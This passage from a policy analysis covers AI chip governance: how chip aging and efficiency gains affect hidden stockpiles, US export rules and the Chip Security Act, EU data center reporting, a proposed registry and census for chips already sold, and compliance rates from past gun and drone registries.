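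The old stock's training ability falls only if *f* is greater than 1 − 1/*a*. If efficiency improves threefold each year, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail annually, and no evidence suggests a failure rate near that. The rate of efficiency improvement is much less certain than the failure rate. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Old chips may benefit less than new ones, since some recent methods rely on features that the A100 lacks, such as 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

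An estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, making up about 3% of world capacity at the end of that year. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and 9% of the smuggled chips fail each year, their share would fall to 0.4% two years later. But the number of models they could train would rise. If someone could gather them in large clusters, they could at first do about 20 three-month training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Two years later, the remaining chips could train about 150 models of the same ability at once, because each model would need only a ninth as many operations.

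The same progress would weaken the treaty's limits. Sixteen H100s at half their rated 8-bit speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which makes a small illegal run impractical. If efficiency improved threefold a year, after two years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days, and the limit would have to fall to about two chips to give the same protection. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict AI research. If those restrictions worked completely, chip failures would start to reduce the danger from hidden chips. But at a failure rate of 9% a year, half of those chips would still work after about seven years.

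All this assumes that a given level of AI ability stays dangerous. If defenders have much stronger models by 2028, a model that would be alarming today might do little harm. That seems plausible for some cyberattacks, since defenders can use better models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor the attacker, and that defenders may be too slow even where they have the long-term advantage. The case for waiting depends more on this question than on the exact rate at which chips fail.

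### Which goals can wait

Waiting for old chips to age is mostly enough for overseeing the largest training runs. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed stock of chips falls behind by a factor of 25 in two years. Better methods don't close the gap, since the leading developers can use them too. Developers also stop using old designs for their biggest models. Among five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last top-ten model trained on it. Waiting works less well for rules with a fixed threshold, such as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. About 3,200 H100s can do a run of that size in three months, no matter how many newer chips exist.

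For export control, the answer depends on which chips a government is worried about. Chips already smuggled into China will matter less and less in a race with American companies that buy new ones every year. But as data centers elsewhere replace their H100s, smugglers could buy the old ones cheaply, so officials can't ignore what happens to retired chips.

An international limit on AI development can't rely on waiting for old chips to age. If the limit held back the frontier, old chips would stop falling behind, and if it also capped chip production, as the draft treaty allows, their share of world capacity would fall much more slowly. Waiting would be even less reliable if someone had already trained a dangerous model. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory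 of two ordinary servers with eight H100s each.

The calculations also start from the day manufacturers stop selling chips without controls, and manufacturers are still selling them. If every new chip had controls starting two years from now, and capacity grew 2.5-fold a year until then, the ungoverned stock would be about six times as large as it is now. Its share of total capacity would then fall at the same rate as in the calculations, but the stock itself would be much larger. Barnett thinks a wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. That may be too strong, since chips wear out, but a government that expects to need an international limit within the next decade has little reason to let the stock grow first.

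## Which laws already reach a chip after it has been sold?

US export law is the main law that applies to AI chips after they are sold, and it applies almost entirely outside the United States. A company in Malaysia may now need a US license to sell a used H100 to another Malaysian company, but resale between two Texans doesn't have to be reported to anyone. Congress may soon add a security requirement for chips abroad. The European Union requires large data centers to report their energy use, but not their chips.

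### How US export law follows a chip

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American products wherever they are. The regulations also cover many foreign products made with American technology, so they apply to Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The regulations measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The main controls start at a TPP of 4,800. The A100 is just above that, at 4,992, and Nvidia's older V100 is well below it.

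An owner may need a license to export a chip from the United States, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new end user or end use within a foreign country. Suppose an American supplier ships 100 H100s to a cloud company in Singapore (an export), which later sells them to a firm in Malaysia (a re-export), which sells them to another Malaysian firm (a transfer). All three steps now require a license, because BIS's interim rule of November 19, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need one. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

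The rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if someone reports the transaction. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They could become a useful partial record of American-owned chips in the five countries, but they cover only new transactions, not chips already there.

In most of Western Europe, the same sales would usually need no license unless the buyer had ties to a restricted country. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company's data center is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. The requirement also applies to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

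Some licenses impose duties on the buyer. In January 2026, BIS began considering applications case by case for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as the H200. The conditions include screening remote users. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) also let data centers in certain countries apply for advance approval as trusted buyers, so that suppliers could ship to them more quickly.

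The export regulations also bar anyone who knows that a chip was exported illegally from buying, selling, storing, using or servicing it. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that it was, so a dealer can't escape the ban by avoiding obvious questions. But a buyer with no reason for suspicion can hold a smuggled chip without breaking this rule, and has no duty to look up its history.

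Companies must keep records of transactions covered by the regulations for five years and show them to BIS on request, but they don't have to send BIS a running list of what they hold. Many chips will outlast these records. BIS can also send officers to check a buyer before approving a license, or to check after delivery that the goods are where they should be. These checks cover only a sample of buyers, and finding chips at the right address doesn't show where they will be next year.

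The controls have not kept all restricted chips out of China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country. That would be about a million H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and the rest of the server. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled through 2025, although SemiAnalysis had another year of data and may count power differently.

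### Why chips inside the United States stay off the books

A sale between two American companies is not an export, so the seller needs no license and makes no report unless it knows that the buyer plans to send the chips abroad or is buying for a restricted company. The buyer can then move the chips to another state, lease them, pledge them to a bank or throw them away without notifying BIS.

Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States. The United States has done more than any other country to control AI chips, but it has no official record of most of them because export records don't cover chips that stay in the country. This makes sense for a law meant to keep goods from foreign adversaries, but it means that export records can't serve as a national registry, let alone as the basis for an international one.

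### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could legally rent them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

The new rule leaves part of that position unchanged. The license requirement still applies to the chips, although some summaries say the rule treats remote access as an export. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications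 case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, added up across the chips. The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that add up to 12,000,000 TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 333 |

At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for extra obligations, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The limit therefore rules out frontier training at a single site but lets a Chinese customer run finished models or train smaller ones.

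A customer might try to rent 700 H100s from each of several data centers. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked" data centers, meaning those that share resources and work as a unified whole. Sites joined for one training run would probably be linked, but sites used separately to answer users' questions might not be. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would add them together.

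The most important provision for chips already sold covers later changes of use. If a data center abroad bought its chips for local customers and then starts providing more than the threshold to a Chinese company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, needs a license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. The change in use counts as a transfer even if the chips never leave their racks. The rule also removes an exemption that foreign companies could otherwise use for products with only a small share of American parts, so building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the license requirement.

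Data centers that were already providing this much computing power before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, according to BIS, they "face future export restrictions". The penalty is probably this indirect because a data center that carries on without a license has made no new export, re-export or transfer for BIS to punish. Losing access to future chips is a serious threat to a growing cloud company, but much less of one to an owner who plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

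Several points are in dispute:

- **Past deals.** Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data center deployments significant but contestable. Operators who rented to Chinese companies can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014.
- **The exemption for recommender systems.** The rule exempts the commercial systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS argues that these don't pose the same threat, but they can run on the same chips as language models. If a customer switched from one to the other, the operator would need a license, and BIS would have to find out about the switch.
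- **Who wrote it.** BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an end to a loophole that China had exploited for years. The early commercial effects look large. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. These are one firm's figures from the rule's first two weeks. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad, which would fit the gap the threshold leaves.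 The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may still change the details.

### The Chip Security Act

The November rule relies on companies to know and disclose who uses their chips. The Chip Security Act would require some way to check where the chips are. Under the House committee version of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, this "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site would qualify. Rehman counts about four options, including location checks by timed messages. Any one of them would be enough, and the Commerce Department would choose.

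The department would have up to a year to require a mechanism for reliably verifying whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that were feasible on the date of enactment. Read literally, that wording could keep the department from requiring a better technique that became feasible six months later. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. She says she has no legal training, but the text she quotes supports her complaint that the bill is slow.

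She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An owner who has sold 50 chips to a smuggler and knows the audit date could borrow 50 others to fill the racks, so an auditor would need to check the chips' serial numbers as well as count them.

The bill would apply to a chip already abroad the next time it changes hands there. If "transfer" has the same meaning as in existing export rules, a new end use might also trigger the requirement, even if the chip stayed in the same building. The owner of an A100 could then comply through an audit if the department allowed that option.

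The semiconductor industry doubts that tracking is feasible. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Representative Foster says Nvidia privately disagrees, but this is one lawmaker's version of a conversation. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds less than three weeks after that report. The announcement is better evidence, and makes it hard to argue that tracking recent chips is infeasible in general. It doesn't show that the software would withstand a determined smuggler, or that anything similar would work on an A100.

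The bill's prospects improved in early December. By July, lawmakers had moved three export control measures into the annual defense bill over Beijing's objections (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the defense bill, and that congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. The Chip Security Act appears to be one of the three. Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century, so a bill in the final package would very likely become law. But as of December 5, Congress had not published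 the final text, and the wording on mechanisms and deadlines could differ from the March version.

### Reporting by data centers

The United States came close to requiring reports on large domestic clusters. In September 2024, BIS proposed that American companies report every quarter if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquired a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size would have about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 at 8-bit. The proposal carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for companies to report the location and total computing power of each such cluster, including those they already possessed.

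BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order. Even if the rule had taken effect, the government would have learned only about a handful of very large facilities, which their owners often announce anyway. A company with 40,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in under three months, would not have had to report its cluster. The threshold for Chinese customers in the November 2026 rule is roughly 65 to 130 times lower.

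The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires reports from data centers, though its purpose is to save energy rather than to track chips. Operators must report each year on any data center whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a room with about 400 H100s would qualify. Operators report the site's location, owner and operator, its installed power, and its energy and water use. The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, and the EU publishes most results in its database as national or EU totals.

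These reports would give regulators a list of buildings to ask about, at least for operators that comply. Operators don't have to state how many accelerators they have, which models they are, or who owns them. A site with 10 megawatts of computing equipment could hold about 7,800 H100s or only a bank's ordinary servers. A company that rents space in someone else's building may not appear in the report at all.

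### What no law yet requires

No US or EU law requires a company to tell the government how many AI chips it owns, and neither the United States nor the European Union has ordered a census of chips already sold. Owners don't have to report a domestic sale, or record that a chip has broken, disappeared or gone to a recycler. For example, the liquidator of a bankrupt American neocloud can auction its chips to domestic buyers without giving regulators a list.

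Existing export controls impose duties only when something happens, such as a shipment, a resale or a new use. An H100 that has sat in the same American server room since 2023, doing the same work for the same owner, triggers none of these duties. To register it, a government would have to impose a duty based on possession alone, which would raise constitutional questions in the United States.

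## How would a registry of chips already sold work?

Most proposals for an AI chip registry start at the factory, where the manufacturer can record each chip before shipping it. A registry of chips already sold has to start with a census, in which sellers report whom they supplied, owners report what they hold, and officials compare the reports. Researchers have already worked out many parts of this process.

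### Where the idea comes from

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a directory of who owns each AI chip, as part of a system for checking large training runs. Chips would save occasional traces of their work, and inspectors would examine the traces on a random sample of chips. The directory would have to be complete, because a developer could otherwise train on chips that inspectors don't know about. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to find, and that a training run small enough to fit on those chips could escape detection.

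CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposed a registry for the narrower purpose of preventing smuggling. BIS would record the owners of exported chips, then check a random sample to see whether the owners still had them.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed that BIS require chipmakers to register new chips and later holders to report transfers. The group expected this to improve export enforcement immediately and later make it possible to limit an organization's computing power. It thought enforcement would be simple because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, but that share counts only chips offered for sale. A registry based on those two companies would miss Google's TPUs, which made up nearly a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

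Sastry and colleagues described an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a shared ledger. Auditors could use it to find out who let a chip leave the legal supply chain, and governments would learn how much computing power each company or country has. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry that would start with allied countries and later require built-in controls on the chips. Ansari compares such a chain of custody to nuclear material accounting. Unlike nuclear material, a missing chip gives off no radiation, so inspectors can't search for it with a detector.

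### Which chips and owners to include

A registry could use US export rules to define which chips it covers. A threshold of 4,800 total processing performance (TPP), limited to data center chips, would include the A100, the H100 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It would exclude the H20, a weaker data center chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay below the threshold, so a registry meant to include the H20 would need a lower threshold. Without the limit to data center chips, the rule would also include the most powerful gaming cards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says governments could probably exempt consumer cards, because anyone who bought enough of them for a large cluster would attract attention.

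Deciding how small a holding to include is harder. CNAS suggests that BIS might exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips, as long as they remain a small part of the market. But a standard server has eight chips, so smugglers could collect 10,000 chips through 1,250 exempt purchases. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which is two H100 servers or about 50 A100s. Aarne and Petrie prefer a low threshold, since registering a chip costs little and governments may later want to oversee chips that seem harmless today.

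A reasonable compromise would be to require anyone with at least eight chips to register, counting affiliated companies' chips together. That would cover every owner of a full server but leave out a researcher with two cards in a workstation. Sellers would still report smaller sales, so officials could notice if one buyer used many names to stay under the threshold.

### What the registry would record

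Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list serial numbers, ownership history, location and declared use as the main entries. A cloud company's customers may change what a chip does every hour, so declared use would have to be very general. For chips already sold, the registry would also need a few entries that help officials match old records:

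| Entry | Who supplies it | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial numbers of the chip and its server | Manufacturer, server maker and owner | Matching records and checking chips |
| Seller and date of purchase | Seller and owner | Tracing the chip's history |
| Legal owner, operator and any lender | Owner | Knowing whom to contact, including after a bankruptcy |
| Building | Operator | Inspection |
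| Status (running, stored, in repair, lost or scrapped) | Owner | Keeping the count accurate |

A serial number is enough to match a chip to its invoice, but a dishonest owner could copy it onto another device. The H100 also contains a secret key that it can use to sign messages and prove its identity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from the most capable states. Sastry and colleagues mention a "physically unclonable function", which identifies a chip by tiny physical differences that nobody can reproduce. Engineers would generally have to build this function into new chips, so for an A100 the registry would rely mainly on the serial number and a physical inspection.

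Repairs would cause a lot of mismatches, because a replacement chip has a different serial number. CNAS assumes that about 5% of AI chips in data centers fail each year. At that rate, about a third of eight-chip servers would have at least one failure a year. Manufacturers could report warranty replacements directly, which would save owners some paperwork.

### The census

A government would first order manufacturers to list the chips they had sold, with serial numbers and buyers. Server makers, distributors and dealers would then add their own sales, bringing the record closer to the current owner. Meanwhile, owners would declare their chips by a deadline. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows 120 days for the first inventory.

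Officials would match the two lists by serial number, with four possible results:

- **Both lists name the same owner.** Officials accept the entry, subject to random checks.
- **The lists name different owners.** The chip has probably changed hands, and officials ask the earlier owner for proof of the sale.
- **Only a seller lists the chip.** Officials contact the last known buyer, who may have sold it, scrapped it, missed the deadline or decided to hide it.
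- **Only an owner lists the chip.** A dealer may have gone out of business or lost its records, someone may have mistyped the number, or the chip may be smuggled or counterfeit.

Aarne and Petrie expect a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of data center chips in a limited number of large buildings. This is plausible, since seven companies own about 78% of the world's AI computing power, and truthful declarations from them would cover that share.

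Their other argument, that export controls already require these companies to keep records, is weaker because those rules don't cover ordinary domestic sales. The duty also lasts only five years, so an exporter that sold A100s in early 2021 may have thrown its records away. A government that wants to use sellers' records should order companies to preserve them well before it starts a census.

Aarne and Petrie admit that perfect coverage would be very hard to reach. No census could prove that a government has no secret data center, and a government could pressure its companies to falsify their records. They expect the missing computing power to be small, comparable to other marginal sources such as consumer chips. Even so, if a census had found 95% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missing 5% would have been about a million, enough for about 30 clusters of 32,000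 H100s.

A census would work better for domestic oversight than for a treaty between rivals. Scher and Thiergart think a government could set up a basic registry within a year but might find it quite difficult to locate the millions of existing chips. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary registration would not be enough for a treaty, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

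### Transfers, losses and random checks

After the census, the buyer and the seller should both report each sale, because a seller reporting alone could name a buyer who never received the chip. Officials would hold the seller responsible until the buyer confirmed receiving the chip. Similarly, Shavit would hold the last holder responsible for unfinished chips that disappeared between factories. The draft treaty's notice period for transfers is 14 days.

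Owners would also report chips they lost or scrapped, with some proof that the scrapped chips were destroyed. Shavit recommends an investigation if an owner reports losing many chips, since the owner may be hiding them.

Officials would check a random sample to find out whether the entries were true. Suppose the registry lists *S* chips and *N* of them are missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is in place is 1 − *N*/*S*, so the chance that *n* checks all find the chip in place is (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, CNAS calculates that officials need

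*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

checks. With a million chips on the list, 10,000 missing and *p* at 90%, this comes to about 230. Repeating the exercise every six months takes about 460 checks a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips.

If *N* of the *S* chips on the list are missing, and *N* is a small share of *S*, it takes about 2.3 × *S*/*N* random checks to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. For a list of 10 million chips, that is about 2,300 checks if 10,000 are missing and about 23,000 if 1,000 are missing. Random checks are therefore better suited to detecting large-scale smuggling than small thefts, which require many more.

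The formula also assumes that the missing chips are on the list. A check of declared chips would not catch someone who bought a smuggled H100 and never declared it, although officials may still be able to find the last legal owner from the sellers' list. Clerical errors would cause some checks to fail too. If 1% of entries were wrong, 230 checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one error, even if nobody had smuggled anything. Officials would have to investigate failed checks to tell smuggling from bad bookkeeping.

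CNAS suggests saving money by having owners mail the selected chips to a US government office at short notice. Staff would read each chip's identifier, check for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. An owner who had sent the chip to China would have trouble getting it back in time. Mailing is easier for a plug-in card than for an H100 mounted on a board with seven others, and CNAS calls on-site inspection the "gold standard". But *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, warns that smugglers can pass an inspection with replica servers that don't work, so inspectors would have to turn each server on and read each chip's identifier.

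### Penalties and amnesty

At one check per 2,000 chips, the owner of an eight-chip server has about a 0.4% chance of a check in any year. If that were the only risk, a fine would have to be about 250 times the profit from an illegal sale to make the sale unprofitable on average. Few governments would fine a small dealer that much. They could instead check dealers and other risky owners more often, as CNAS recommends, and trusted cloud companies less often.

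Penalties could also affect an owner's business. CNAS suggests that BIS could temporarily deny an owner new chips after a failed check. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments seize undeclared chips at the border and cut off offenders' access to firmware updates or cloud services. Losing new chips or updates would hurt a growing cloud company much more than someone who only wants to keep an old cluster running.

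The first census would probably need an amnesty as well. Knowingly holding an illegally exported chip is an offense under US export rules, so declaring one could amount to a confession. A government could promise not to prosecute people who declare such chips before the deadline, while still pursuing the smugglers who supplied them. The amnesty should cover only chips acquired before the government announced it, or it would encourage people to buy more smuggled chips before the deadline.

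### One server's history

Suppose a design firm in Ohio bought a server with eight H100s from a dealer in 2023, and the United States holds a census of AI chips in 2027. Nvidia's records list the server maker as the buyer of the chips, the server maker's records list the dealer, and the dealer's invoice lists the firm. The firm declares the server, its eight chips, its office address and the bank that holds the server as collateral. Seven of the serial numbers match the sales records. The eighth doesn't match because the chip is a warranty replacement from 2025, as Nvidia's repair records show.

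In 2028, the firm pays off the bank and sells the server to a broker. Both companies report the sale, and the broker becomes responsible for the chips. The broker then ships the server abroad without a license but leaves the registry entry unchanged.

If officials checked only one chip in 2,000, they would probably never select this server. But if they checked a tenth of brokers' chips every year, they would have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) each year of selecting at least one of its eight chips. Suppose they select one and give the broker three days to produce it. The broker says it is being repaired but can't name the repair shop. Officials ask to see the other seven chips, inspect the rest of the broker's stock and bar the broker from buying more. They know who last had the server and that it disappeared after the 2028 sale, but they still have to find it.

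### Registering chips or data centers

A government could register data centers instead of chips. There are far fewer of them, they can't move, and the EU already collects reports from many of them. Scher and Thiergart still prefer to track chips under an international agreement, for three reasons.

Small data centers are easy to hide. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use, and a state could put it in an existing data center among ordinary servers. It could then split one training run across twenty such sites, using 100,000 chips in total. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a state that wanted to break an agreement could afford it.

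Most data centers also have little to do with AI. In 2024, AI used less than a fifth of the industry's electricity, though that share has probably grown since. Inspecting every medium-sized data center would waste effort and could expose classified government networks that have no AI chips.

Scher and Thiergart's remaining argument is that only a few factories make advanced chips, so governments can record them at the source. This is a good reason to register new chips, but a much weaker one for chips already sold, which left the factory years ago. For these, a list of data centers would be a useful starting point. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such a list may be enough for domestic rules, where companies are less likely to build secret sites.

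A chip registry and a data center registry are most useful together. Inspectors can use the chip registry to check whether declared chips are where they should be, and may find undeclared chips when they visit declared data centers. Aarne and Petrie would therefore register both, and have inspectors look for unregistered clusters in data centers. Neither registry would help much in finding undeclared chips in a building that is also undeclared.

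### Cost, secrecy and privacy

CNAS estimates that a full program for exported chips would cost about $11 million a year with 500 inspections and $12 million with 5,000. Most of this would pay for about three staff at a central office and one at each of 30 regional offices. Twelve million dollars would buy only about 400 H100s, so cost is a weak objection to random checks. But the estimate dates from 2023 and leaves out the census, which would require matching millions of old records and answering questions from thousands of confused owners. BIS would also need Congress to fund the registry, since Convergence Analysis notes that a president could order BIS to create one but usually couldn't give it more money.

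Checks should not disrupt data centers much. CNAS expects operators to remove about one chip in every 2,000 each year for inspection, compared with 13 to 100 in every 2,000 because of failures. The burden would be heavier for a small company with no spare chips, so CNAS proposes that BIS lend replacements.

Data security is a more serious concern. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with detailed reports on AI development, including what companies do with their chips, would be an attractive target for spies, and that its staff could take secrets to a competitor or another country. A list of chips and owners would reveal less, but a thief could still use it to find a building to rob, or a foreign military to find one to attack. Officials could reduce the damage from a leak by storing addresses separately from owners' names, or by recording only the region and requiring owners to give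 the exact address when inspectors select a chip. The second option would make surprise inspections harder because the request would alert the owner.

Companies may also object that the registry could reveal to competitors how much computing power they have. This objection is weak for the largest companies, because outsiders already publish estimates and the companies often announce their own clusters. A neocloud has more to lose if customers or lenders learn from a leak that thousands of its chips are in storage. The registry could leave out the most valuable secrets, because it doesn't need to record customers, prices or what the chips compute.

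Privacy matters most for small owners. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a registry, and suggest limiting it to certain chips or large quantities. They point out that governments already track many transactions, and that US businesses must report cash payments above $10,000. Eight new H100s cost about $240,000, so a threshold of eight chips would affect very few private individuals.

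That threshold may not last. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous if AI developers keep finding ways to train the same models with fewer chips, and they consider monitoring such computers morally undesirable. Aarne and Petrie see a broad registry as a way to make further controls easier to impose later, which they count as an advantage but some owners will see as a reason not to register.

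## Would owners register chips they already have?

The largest owners would almost certainly register their chips, and many small ones probably wouldn't. Since a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, a census could miss more than half of all owners and still record about 95% of the capacity. This is a guess based on what happened when people and firms had to register guns, drones, companies, data centers and chemical plants they already had. In most of these cases nobody knew how many owners there were, so the published compliance rates are much less certain than they look.

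### Guns

Connecticut, New York and Illinois banned the sale of certain semi-automatic guns, which their laws call assault weapons. People who already owned one could keep it if they registered it with the state police.

Connecticut's deadline was January 1, 2014. Owners who missed it risked a large fine and jail, according to Connecticut Public (2014). NRA-ILA (2013), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, told its members that a first offense was only a misdemeanor if the owner could prove they had the gun before the ban. Many owners applied in the last few days, and BuzzFeed's *There Are More Than 50,000 Assault Weapons In Connecticut* put the total at 50,242 applications.

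Haar's *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons* gives two estimates of compliance with the law. If 350,000 guns stayed unregistered, the compliance rate was 13%. The more cautious estimate starts from 460,000 background checks on rifle buyers since 1998. About a quarter of the rifles sold in those years were AR-15s, which implies 115,000 AR-15s and a compliance rate of 44%. The 44% figure is probably too high, because the estimate leaves out private sales and every other model the law covered.

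New York's SAFE Act of January 2013 gave owners until April 2014 to register their assault weapons. Failing to register could be anything from a misdemeanor to a felony with up to four years in prison, according to *New York Gun Owners Defy SAFE Act*, an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom. The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015) reported that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 guns by mid-2015. The police released these figures only after a court order.

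The compliance rate usually given for New York is 4%, which is the number of registered guns divided by a gun industry trade association's estimate of one million. Hudson Valley One's *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2016) treats the million as the number of guns, but The Trace treats it as the number of owners, which would make the rate 2.4%. A gun advocate in the Utica Observer-Dispatch's *SAFE Act under assault* (2015) put the number of guns at 2 to 4 million. People who dislike the law have a reason to guess high, but even if the trade association's figure was five times too large, more than three-quarters of the guns were not registered.

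Illinois gun owners had until January 1, 2024, to register assault weapons. The West Kentucky Star's *Less than 1% of Illinois gun owners have registered so-called assault weapons* gives the maximum penalty as a $25,000 fine and several years in prison. By the deadline, about 29,000 owners had registered some 69,000 guns, according to The Illinoize's *69,000 Assault Weapons Registered by December 31*. Late registrations in January raised the number of owners to 35,224.

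That is about 1.5% of the 2.4 million people with an Illinois gun license. Opponents of the law quoted this figure widely, but it's a poor measure of compliance because some license holders own no gun, including a reader quoted in Capitol Fax's *Lost in the weapons registry coverage is the actual assault weapons ban* (2024). NPR Illinois (2024) mentions a national poll in which about 20% of gun owners had an AR-15-style rifle. If the same share of Illinois license holders had one, there were 480,000 owners and 7% registered. NPR Illinois also reports that gun advocates and experts put the number of affected owners in the tens of thousands, which would mean at least 35% registered.

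Canada created a much larger registry. A 1995 law required owners to register every rifle and shotgun by the start of 2003, a deadline later extended by six months, and made it an offense to keep an unregistered one. Owners registered about 7 million guns. Government surveys suggested that Canadians had about 8 million, which would put the registration rate close to 90%, but some critics thought there were at least twice that many. The rate may have been higher partly because the same law required every owner to get a license, so the police already had their names. The registry also cost far more than planned. The government had expected fees to cover nearly all of its cost, but in 2002 auditors projected that the whole program would cost more than C$1 billion. Parliament abolished the registration of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012 and ordered officials to destroy most of the records.

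### Drones

Drone owners had much less to object to. The US Federal Aviation Administration required hobbyists to register if they owned a drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. Existing owners had until February 19, 2016, and registration was free for the first 30 days (FAA, 2015). After that it cost $5. Owners who ignored the rule risked a fine and jail (Fortune, 2017), though the agency usually just explains the rule to people it catches. Three days before the deadline, 342,000 owners had registered, according to AOPA's *Drone deadline arrives*.

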